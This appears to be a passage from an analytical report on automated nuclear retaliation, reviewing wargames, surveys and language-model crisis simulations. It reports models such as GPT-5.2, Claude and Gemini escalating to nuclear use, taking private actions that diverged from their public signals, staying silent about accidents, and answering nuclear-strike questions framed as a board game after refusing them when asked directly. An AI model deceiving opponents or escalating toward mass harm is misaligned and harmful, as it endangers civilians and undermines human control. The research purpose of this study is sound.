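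The average effect is also hard to apply to a crisis in which one person may make the decision. If a British prime minister were like an MP picked at random, the nine-point effect would mean that automating the threat changed the government's position in about one crisis in eleven. But prime ministers differ from typical MPs, and they would have intelligence briefings and personal responsibility for the outcome. Schwartz and Horowitz also surveyed only Britons about an automated Russian system, so their results can't show how a Russian or Chinese leader, with a different idea of deterrence, would respond to an American one.

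## Wargames with human players

In wargames, people play officials for several hours, often in groups that have to debate and reach a decision. Players can also come up with moves that the designers of a questionnaire would not have listed. In the largest game on this subject, some players proposed automated retaliation without having been told about it.

### A hack that stops a nuclear launch

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer's *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) analyzes a wargame that 580 people played in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. More than half the players had at least 15 years of professional experience, and about one in six had nuclear expertise. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a fictional country, Our State, and had about three hours for two scenarios.

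In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbor called Other State stirs up an uprising in a disputed region of Our State. It declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, more severe scenario, Other State has invaded and mobilized its nuclear forces, and it is considering using them first. For each scenario, teams wrote a plan drawing on a list of 16 possible actions, and players then answered questions individually.

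The teams differed only in whether they received two pieces of intelligence. One was that they had an "exploit", a hack that would probably stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The other was that Other State had the same kind of hack against their own command. Schneider and colleagues described the two hacks in nearly identical words and randomly gave each team both pieces of intelligence, one or neither.

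| | Exploit only | Exploit and exposed | Exposed only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used the exploit, first scenario | 45% | About half that | – | – |
| Used the exploit, severe scenario | 82% | 92% | – | – |
| Used nuclear weapons, first scenario | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Used nuclear weapons, severe scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

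Most teams were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In the severe scenario, 81% put their nuclear forces on alert but only 9% used them.

With 115 teams, each condition had about 29, and slightly fewer in the severe scenario because some groups played only the first. The 21% is therefore probably about six teams, and the 11% about three. A gap of three teams could easily be chance, so the game does not show that being exposed made teams with an exploit more careful. The exploit itself had a much clearer effect. If it made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 500 chance that all nine or so teams that used nuclear weapons would come from the half that had the exploit.

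### Fear and overconfidence

No team with only the vulnerability used nuclear weapons, although many scholars had expected the exposed teams to be the most likely to strike first. Many players in these teams said being exposed had made them more restrained about using nuclear weapons (60% in the first scenario and 48% in the severe one). Some explained that they weren't sure their own weapons would work.

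Exposure makes waiting riskier, because an attack might go unanswered. It also makes striking first riskier, because some launch orders might not get through, leaving the enemy more weapons to retaliate with. The second risk seems to have mattered more to these players. However, the teams with neither condition didn't use nuclear weapons either, so the evidence that exposure increased restraint comes mainly from players' explanations of their own choices.

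The exploit lowers *k*, the loss from striking first, because it prevents the rival from retaliating. Suppose a team that strikes first loses 60 if the rival can retaliate and 5 if the exploit works. Suppose also that the team would lose 100 if attacked and sees a 25% chance of that happening, so its expected loss from waiting is 25. Two teams could read the same intelligence report and still differ in how confident they are in the exploit. A team that is 90% sure it will work expects to lose 10.5 by striking, so it strikes, while a team that is 50% sure expects to lose 32.5, so it waits.

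Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence was more dangerous than fear. In the severe scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to disable Other State's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included hacking its command. Nineteen of those 39 combined the hack with other attacks, such as air strikes. Players often chose the hack because they thought it was covert and therefore less likely to escalate the conflict.

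Teams without an exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence than teams with one, which were told in their briefing that it had a high probability of success. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included a hack of the rival's nuclear command in their plans for the severe scenario. Players also tended to play down their own vulnerability, even though its description was almost the same as the exploit's.

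Teams sometimes restrained their own leaders. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal". Nobody can overrule an American president this way, so a game played by teams may understate the danger in a country where one person decides.

### Players who reached for a dead hand

Another way many exposed teams dealt with the threat to their command was to let their weapons fire without it. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another wanted to disconnect its command system and bring it "to an autonomous level". A third, which also had an exploit, authorized lower commanders to launch after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and wanted Other State to know this. A fourth would have announced that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch on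 its own authority if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

These players arrived at the commitment argument within a few hours. Several wanted the rival to know about the automation, unlike the Soviet leaders who hid Perimeter. Their plans also fit Horowitz's hypothesis that doubt about the ability to retaliate encourages automation. But Schneider and colleagues quote only a handful of such plans, and the players might sometimes have used "autonomous" to mean control by local commanders rather than software.

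The teams had no live opponent to hear their announcements or react to them, and the second scenario did not depend on what a team had done in the first. This made the teams easy to compare, but the game could not show how their plans might have conflicted.

For example, the third team could have faced a rival in its own position, with both an exploit and an exposed command. Teams in that position hacked the other side's command about 22% of the time in the first scenario and 92% of the time in the severe one. If the third team had kept its order in force against such a rival, each successful hack would have met its condition for a nuclear launch, even though the hackers would have thought they were choosing one of the less dangerous options.

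The announcement might have stopped them from striking. The team that was 90% sure of its exploit expected to lose 10.5 by striking first. If it now saw a 50% chance that the rival's missiles would fire even when the hack cut them off from their leaders, its expected loss from striking would rise to about 35. It would then wait if it still put the chance of being attacked at 25%. But if the announcement also made it fear an accidental launch, and it raised that chance to 40%, it would strike.

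### How realistic the hack was

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one was likely to be. If it had changed nothing, they could have concluded that weaker exploits wouldn't matter. But it did change how teams behaved, so the game doesn't show how they would have used a more realistic exploit.

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) later argued that the danger depends on how a country builds its networks. If a few central hubs carry all the orders, one successful hack could disable the whole system, and an attacker who knew this might feel confident enough to strike first. A network with many small hubs and several routes between them is much harder to disable, though it is slower and more expensive. Nuclear command has to be quite centralized because only a few people may order a launch. But its central hubs are among the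 hardest targets to hack, and Schneider does not expect cyberattacks to have the "Armageddon effects" that many people fear.

Schneider now worries most about hackers who insert false data or make operators distrust all their data. Either could cause an accidental launch if a country that feared hacking had already put its forces on alert or predelegated launch authority. Schneider adds that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, citing both the wargame and the Cold War record. The wargame supports this claim only indirectly, because its hack blocked launches and did not create false warnings.

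### When people cannot read a machine's moves

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports on a wargame in which each side reacted to the other's moves in a conventional crisis. The game was set in a future where China dominates East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all sides have AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, who led the work, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

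According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's move-by-move account of the game, China left many decisions to AI but still had crews on its ships and submarines. The United States and Japan had people make most decisions and used more uncrewed vehicles.

China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded by hacking a Chinese aircraft carrier to cut it off from the AI that advised Chinese commanders. This had little effect because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on the AI. Japan and the United States then held a naval exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands, which China only watched. The two allies had set their ships' missile defenses to fire automatically, and players used settings like this to signal resolve.

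Next, on its AI's advice, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The Japanese and American forces sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard, causing the first deaths.

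The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. Wong said the first deaths "really raised the temperature". China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets and declared victory after they took casualties and withdrew. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence relies on, especially signals that someone wants to de-escalate. The destroyer shows the opposite problem, since people could not understand a machine's move. An automated system that responded to an attack with one small nuclear strike, meant to leave room for negotiation, might run into both problems.

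RAND concluded that escalation is more likely when machines make the decisions and people are on the battlefield than when people decide and machines do the fighting. Machines may act before anyone can intervene, and deaths create pressure to retaliate. This is plausible, but one game is weak evidence. Each side had only one of these combinations, and China also had more aggressive aims, which could explain the result just as well.

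RAND also reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, however, misunderstanding and revenge seem to have caused the turning points more than speed did. The side that relied more on human judgment caused the first deaths, after tolerating several losses of uncrewed equipment. It also lost the initiative, since China could choose when to escalate. A government drawing lessons from this game might hand more decisions to machines.

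### When the rival's AI is a mystery

CSIS tested more directly whether knowledge of a rival's AI changes what people do. In early 2023 it ran two crisis games with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, was in a dispute with Purple State, another nuclear power. Green State and Purple State could both retaliate after a first strike. CSIS randomly assigned players to one of two groups. One group had an intelligence estimate showing that Purple State's AI was comparable to Green State's, while the other knew that Purple State used AI but not how much or for what.

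The players didn't know that Purple State was following a script and would escalate no matter what they did. The first round was a crisis short of fighting. In the second, Purple State hit two Orange State bases with missiles, killing about 20 Orange State soldiers and four Green State advisers. In the third, it launched large-scale attacks on both countries, including on Green State's early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

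In the second and third rounds, players rated the risk that their own response would lead to escalation, on a scale from 1 (no risk) to 6 (a large nuclear attack on civilians). The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly in either round, but with only 14 or 15 people in each group, the games could reliably detect only a large difference. If ratings typically varied by about one point from person to person, a game of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between the groups of about one point.

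The groups differed in how strongly they responded to the large-scale attack. Players who knew about Purple State's AI preferred limited strikes and tried to leave a way out of the crisis. The other group chose a more aggressive conventional response, hoping that a sharp escalation would end the fighting. The first round showed a hint of the same pattern. The group that knew about the AI chose the mildest kind of response ten times and the other group only four, but the overall strength of their responses did not differ significantly.

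The difference in the third round may be real, but CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups. If it used the usual 5% significance threshold and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26%. The players in each group also talked to one another, so one persuasive person could have swayed the whole group.

Players who knew about the rival's AI tended to favor attacking the systems that helped Purple State decide, partly to slow the crisis down and give people time to respond. Against a system like Perimeter, an attack that cut the leaders' communications could instead speed the crisis up, because lost contact was one of the conditions for a launch. CSIS warns that blinding an adversary could trigger a "dead hand". Some players also worried that an AI cut off from new information would give its leaders outdated advice.

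### Trusting one's own AI and fearing the rival's

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran an exercise on AI in nuclear command for the US State Department. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the scenario, a crisis among four fictional countries in which AI researchers and policy specialists advised a national leader. The players first decided whether to adopt AI in nuclear command, then how to respond when a rival adopted it. Later rounds added software that combined data from many sensors, software that advised on decisions, hackers who attacked that advice, and AI that helped choose targets.

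The players trusted human advisers more than machines. They asked how accurate the systems were, whether anyone had tested them properly, and whether hackers had corrupted their data. They were fairly comfortable with a program for reducing casualties but much less so with one that analyzed the risk of escalation. Yet they were willing to leave the systems on during the crisis, partly to see how well the systems worked. A president who planned only to observe a warning program might still find a report of an attack hard to ignore.

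This distrust contrasts with the public's readiness to follow an untested algorithm in the aircraft-recognition experiment. The AI researchers in the exercise may have made everyone more skeptical. Wehsener and colleagues acknowledge that officials might have behaved very differently without them.

Players worried that a rival might skip testing to deploy AI sooner. Some considered sharing testing methods, since a safer rival system would make an accidental nuclear war less likely, but sharing too much could also help the rival improve its weapons. Some suggested telling the rival that the players' own AI was still experimental. This is the opposite of announcing a dead hand, because it is meant to reassure the rival by playing down the machine's importance, but a suspicious rival might not believe either message.

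### Bolder, more careful or neither

| Game | What players believed about the rival | How they responded |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | They could stop it from launching | Bolder, with more hacking and some nuclear use |
| Schneider and colleagues | It could stop them from launching | Mostly restrained, but some predelegated or automated launch |
| RAND | AI chose many of its moves | Confused at first, then escalated after losing uncrewed equipment |
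| CSIS | It had AI of unknown extent | A stronger conventional response but no clear change in nuclear fears |
| Wehsener and colleagues | It might be using poorly tested AI | More worried; the exercise did not measure whether this changed their choices |

No players in these games were told that a rival would retaliate automatically, so the games don't directly test whether that belief makes people bolder or more careful. The closest evidence is that teams with an exploit became bolder when they thought they could prevent retaliation. Automated retaliation is meant to convince rivals that they can't. If the same reasoning works in reverse, a rival that believed the system was reliable should be more careful about striking first. This is an inference, and it assumes that the exploit wouldn't disable the system.

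Players in the large wargame who doubted their own weapons became more restrained, while CSIS's players responded more forcefully when they didn't understand the rival's AI. Both results could be right, because the first concerns nuclear use and the second concerns conventional attacks. Together they suggest that a vague hint about automation, like Medvedev's, could make a rival readier to launch heavy conventional attacks without making it more willing to use nuclear weapons. Those attacks could be enough to trigger a nuclear launch by a state that has automated its retaliation.

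In a direct test, two live teams would play each other. Researchers would randomly decide whether one team had automated its retaliation, and the other team would learn of it in only some games. Recruiting enough teams would be difficult. If 10% of teams struck first without automation, researchers would need about 200 pairs of teams in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. Schneider and colleagues had 115 teams in all. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which studied 214 national security experts, also used language models to simulate teams, which is much easier than recruiting people.

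Even in a game of that size, players would face no more real consequences than survey respondents, though they might act more responsibly because colleagues were watching. About 18% of the players in the large wargame were students or had entry-level jobs, and 71% were American, so the results are weak evidence of how Chinese or Russian leaders would behave. Schelling, who ran many such games, thought they were useful because nobody can list the things that have never occurred to them. By that standard, the plans for a dead hand are a useful discovery, even though the games cannot show how often a real government would choose one.

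## Crises simulated with language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from large amounts of existing writing. A researcher can describe a crisis to one, ask it to act as a national leader, and have it choose an action from a list and explain the choice. These simulations show how some models act when asked to decide, but not how human adversaries would react to a state that relied on such models. CSIS asked its human players a question closer to the latter.

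### The first comparisons

*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which language models ran invented countries. The models tended to escalate, often suddenly, and on rare occasions used nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most was the only one whose developer had not trained it on human feedback, a stage in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This suggests that such training encourages restraint, but the evidence is weak because the study included only one model without it.

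*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 teams of human experts with teams simulated by three OpenAI models in the same crisis, a confrontation between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The simulated players also agreed with each other too readily, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their actions. This insensitivity is a serious weakness in a tool for studying deterrence, which depends on who the adversary is.

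The game had no nuclear options, and a team's choices in the first move did not affect the second. Later researchers used newer models, let them play against each other over many turns, and repeated questions to see whether the answers changed.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

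On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at once. The ladder of actions had 30 steps, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. Any nuclear step, even a warning, carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that raised the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident was told that the extra escalation was unintended.

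| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

At least one side reached tactical nuclear use, a strike on a military target, in 95% of the games. This count includes two higher steps that are only threats, so the share of games with an actual strike may be a little lower. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step that an accident escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight steps that meant conceding, even when it was losing.

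### Whether the threats deterred

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, which include warnings as well as attacks. At the tactical threshold, they de-escalated 18% of the time. In an appendix that breaks these cases down by model, the total is 4 out of 28, or 14%; one more de-escalation would make it 18%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 31%.

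Payne's conclusion that nuclear threats rarely deterred is harsh, because it counts a threat as a failure if the opponent stayed at the same level, even if the opponent would otherwise have escalated further. Making an opponent back down is compellence, which is harder than deterrence. The figures also lack a comparison with conventional moves. If opponents de-escalated after 10% of conventional moves, nuclear moves would look fairly effective, but if they did so after 40%, nuclear moves would look counterproductive.

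The few threats that succeeded came from a side that had already shown it would follow through, and signals alone had little effect. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, which built trust, but its mid-level and high-level actions went beyond its signals 60–70% of the time.

GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem in the open-ended games. Opponents often rated it as highly credible, but they expected restraint from it, so they escalated. It lost all of those games against the other models despite having the stronger nuclear force. It was in a position like that of the victim in the two-move game, whose rival knows that it will not retaliate. Schelling was concerned with making threats credible, and a reputation for keeping one's word does not help a player that only ever signals mild action.

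This changed when games had a deadline. In one such game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would launch a conventional attack on the 19th. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes on military targets, and an accident then escalated them into all-out war.

Payne also argues that credibility on both sides can speed up a war, because two copies of Claude that found each other highly credible reached nuclear use by turn 4 and finished by turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. Two copies of Gemini, which distrusted each other, finished in only nine turns. Each pairing played only one game, so it's hard to attribute these differences to credibility rather than to the models' different habits.

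After a simulated accident, the prompts suggested that the affected model consider telling its opponent, but no model did so explicitly, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. If systems like these ran both sides of a real crisis, one side's accidental launch might look like an attack to the other, even when a short message could have explained it.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

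*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses shorter questions and repeats them. Experts in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concern a crisis or war, and the rest cover arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the crisis scenarios, a model advises a named nuclear state and picks one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

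Eight American and Chinese models answered every version of every scenario five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers. The main score is how often a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons, and no answer counts as correct.

That score ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of it came from threats, since every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers and Claude never did. The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same crisis prompt all agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

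The country being advised affected the models' choices more than the wording did. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect actual policy, as when answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the score by at most eight points.

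Part of the gap between nuclear use in under 2% of answers and in 95% of games arises because each game includes many actions, any of which could be a nuclear strike. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 actions between the two sides. If each action independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half the games would include at least one. A 9% chance per action would produce nuclear use in about 95% of games.

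### What the set-up contributes

The rest of the gap probably comes from how the researchers designed their tests. Three of them used GPT-5.2, so their results show how much the same model's behavior can vary from test to test.

| Situation | What GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|
| Payne's games without a deadline | Tactical nuclear use or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne's games with a deadline | Tactical nuclear use or higher in every game |
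| Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| A final move against a state with no nuclear weapons | A nuclear launch in 100% of English runs |

The last row comes from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). Touchent told models that their leaders expected to win and that the other side could not retaliate, so the row shows what a model does when nothing deters it.

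Payne's rules also favored escalation. Models that held back lost territory, accidents could only escalate the conflict, and threats against cities counted in full only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitating meant annihilation. A forum post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the totals for each model include escalations that the model never chose. The stories also varied along with the deadlines, so the deadlines alone can't explain GPT-5.2's change in behavior.

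League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a small test of this suspicion. AI players found ways out of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons against each other only when that side had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne, they also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they don't know which difference between the two designs mattered.

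Another explanation is the models' training data. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, while their private doubts seldom reach the training data. A model may therefore have learned deterrence from the threats without learning how often leaders hold back from carrying them out. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both 2024 studies, told Politico that it was "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation", according to The Decoder.

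The two explanations are compatible. A model steeped in this literature might escalate only when its instructions make winning the goal.

The models also have no city or family to lose. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, so the games are a poor guide to how human leaders would behave. This matters less if the question is how a machine would behave in a real command system, since that machine would have nothing to lose either. A bigger problem is that models may act differently when a scenario is presented as a game. Touchent found that several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike but would answer the same question when it was posed as a move in a board game.

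Results also go out of date quickly. Touchent and Jensen and colleagues had already used newer versions of Claude than Payne did. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in Payne's games but not in the benchmark, which could be because of the new version, the new questions or both.

None of these researchers varied whether a rival's retaliation was automatic. They could easily do so by telling one model, in half the games, that any nuclear attack on its opponent would trigger a launch that nobody could stop. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that large numbers of simulations could stress-test such ideas. The simulations might expose a gap in a theory, but League and Dawson warn that running one model a thousand times only measures its biases more precisely. Researchers would still need human participants to learn how people react.

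### What a rival could learn

A government that has promised human control of its nuclear weapons could still use a language model to summarize intelligence or draft options for a leader. Shanahan warns that even models used for routine planning can affect nuclear decisions. A rival that knew which model the government used could run the same simulated crisis through it thousands of times, which nobody can do with a president. League and Dawson think that knowing the model could help a state predict its adversary.

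A predictable model would help stability if it reliably recommended retaliation after a nuclear attack and restraint at all other times. A rival would then expect retaliation if it struck first and have little reason to fear a first strike against itself. But a model that was predictably restrained would invite the treatment GPT-5.2 received. A rival could also search for the largest attack that the model would advise its leader to tolerate.

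A model that gives inconsistent advice might still deter an attack. Suppose a rival's tests show that the model recommends retaliation 30% of the time, and the rival expects the leader to follow its advice. That would deter an attack in the earlier peacetime example but not in the grave crisis, where deterrence required a 55% chance of retaliation. This resembles Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", except that the model's owner did not choose the odds. The inconsistency might also lead the model to recommend a nuclear strike when no attack had occurred, which would give the rival more reason to strike first.

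The rival's tests could also be badly wrong, because the rival would not know the owner's instructions, data or additional training. In one of Touchent's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese, although the rest of the prompt was the same English text. Those were attacks on a defenseless country, but recommendations to retaliate might be just as sensitive to such changes. A rival whose tests showed the model recommending retaliation in 37% of runs would attack in the grave crisis, which would be a terrible mistake if the real figure was 93%.

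Gemini made a similar mistake when it predicted GPT-5.2's behavior on the 19th turn from its long restraint. A state whose system seemed mild in every test but retaliated in a real crisis would have the same problem as the owner of a secret doomsday machine, because adversaries who didn't expect retaliation wouldn't be deterred by it.
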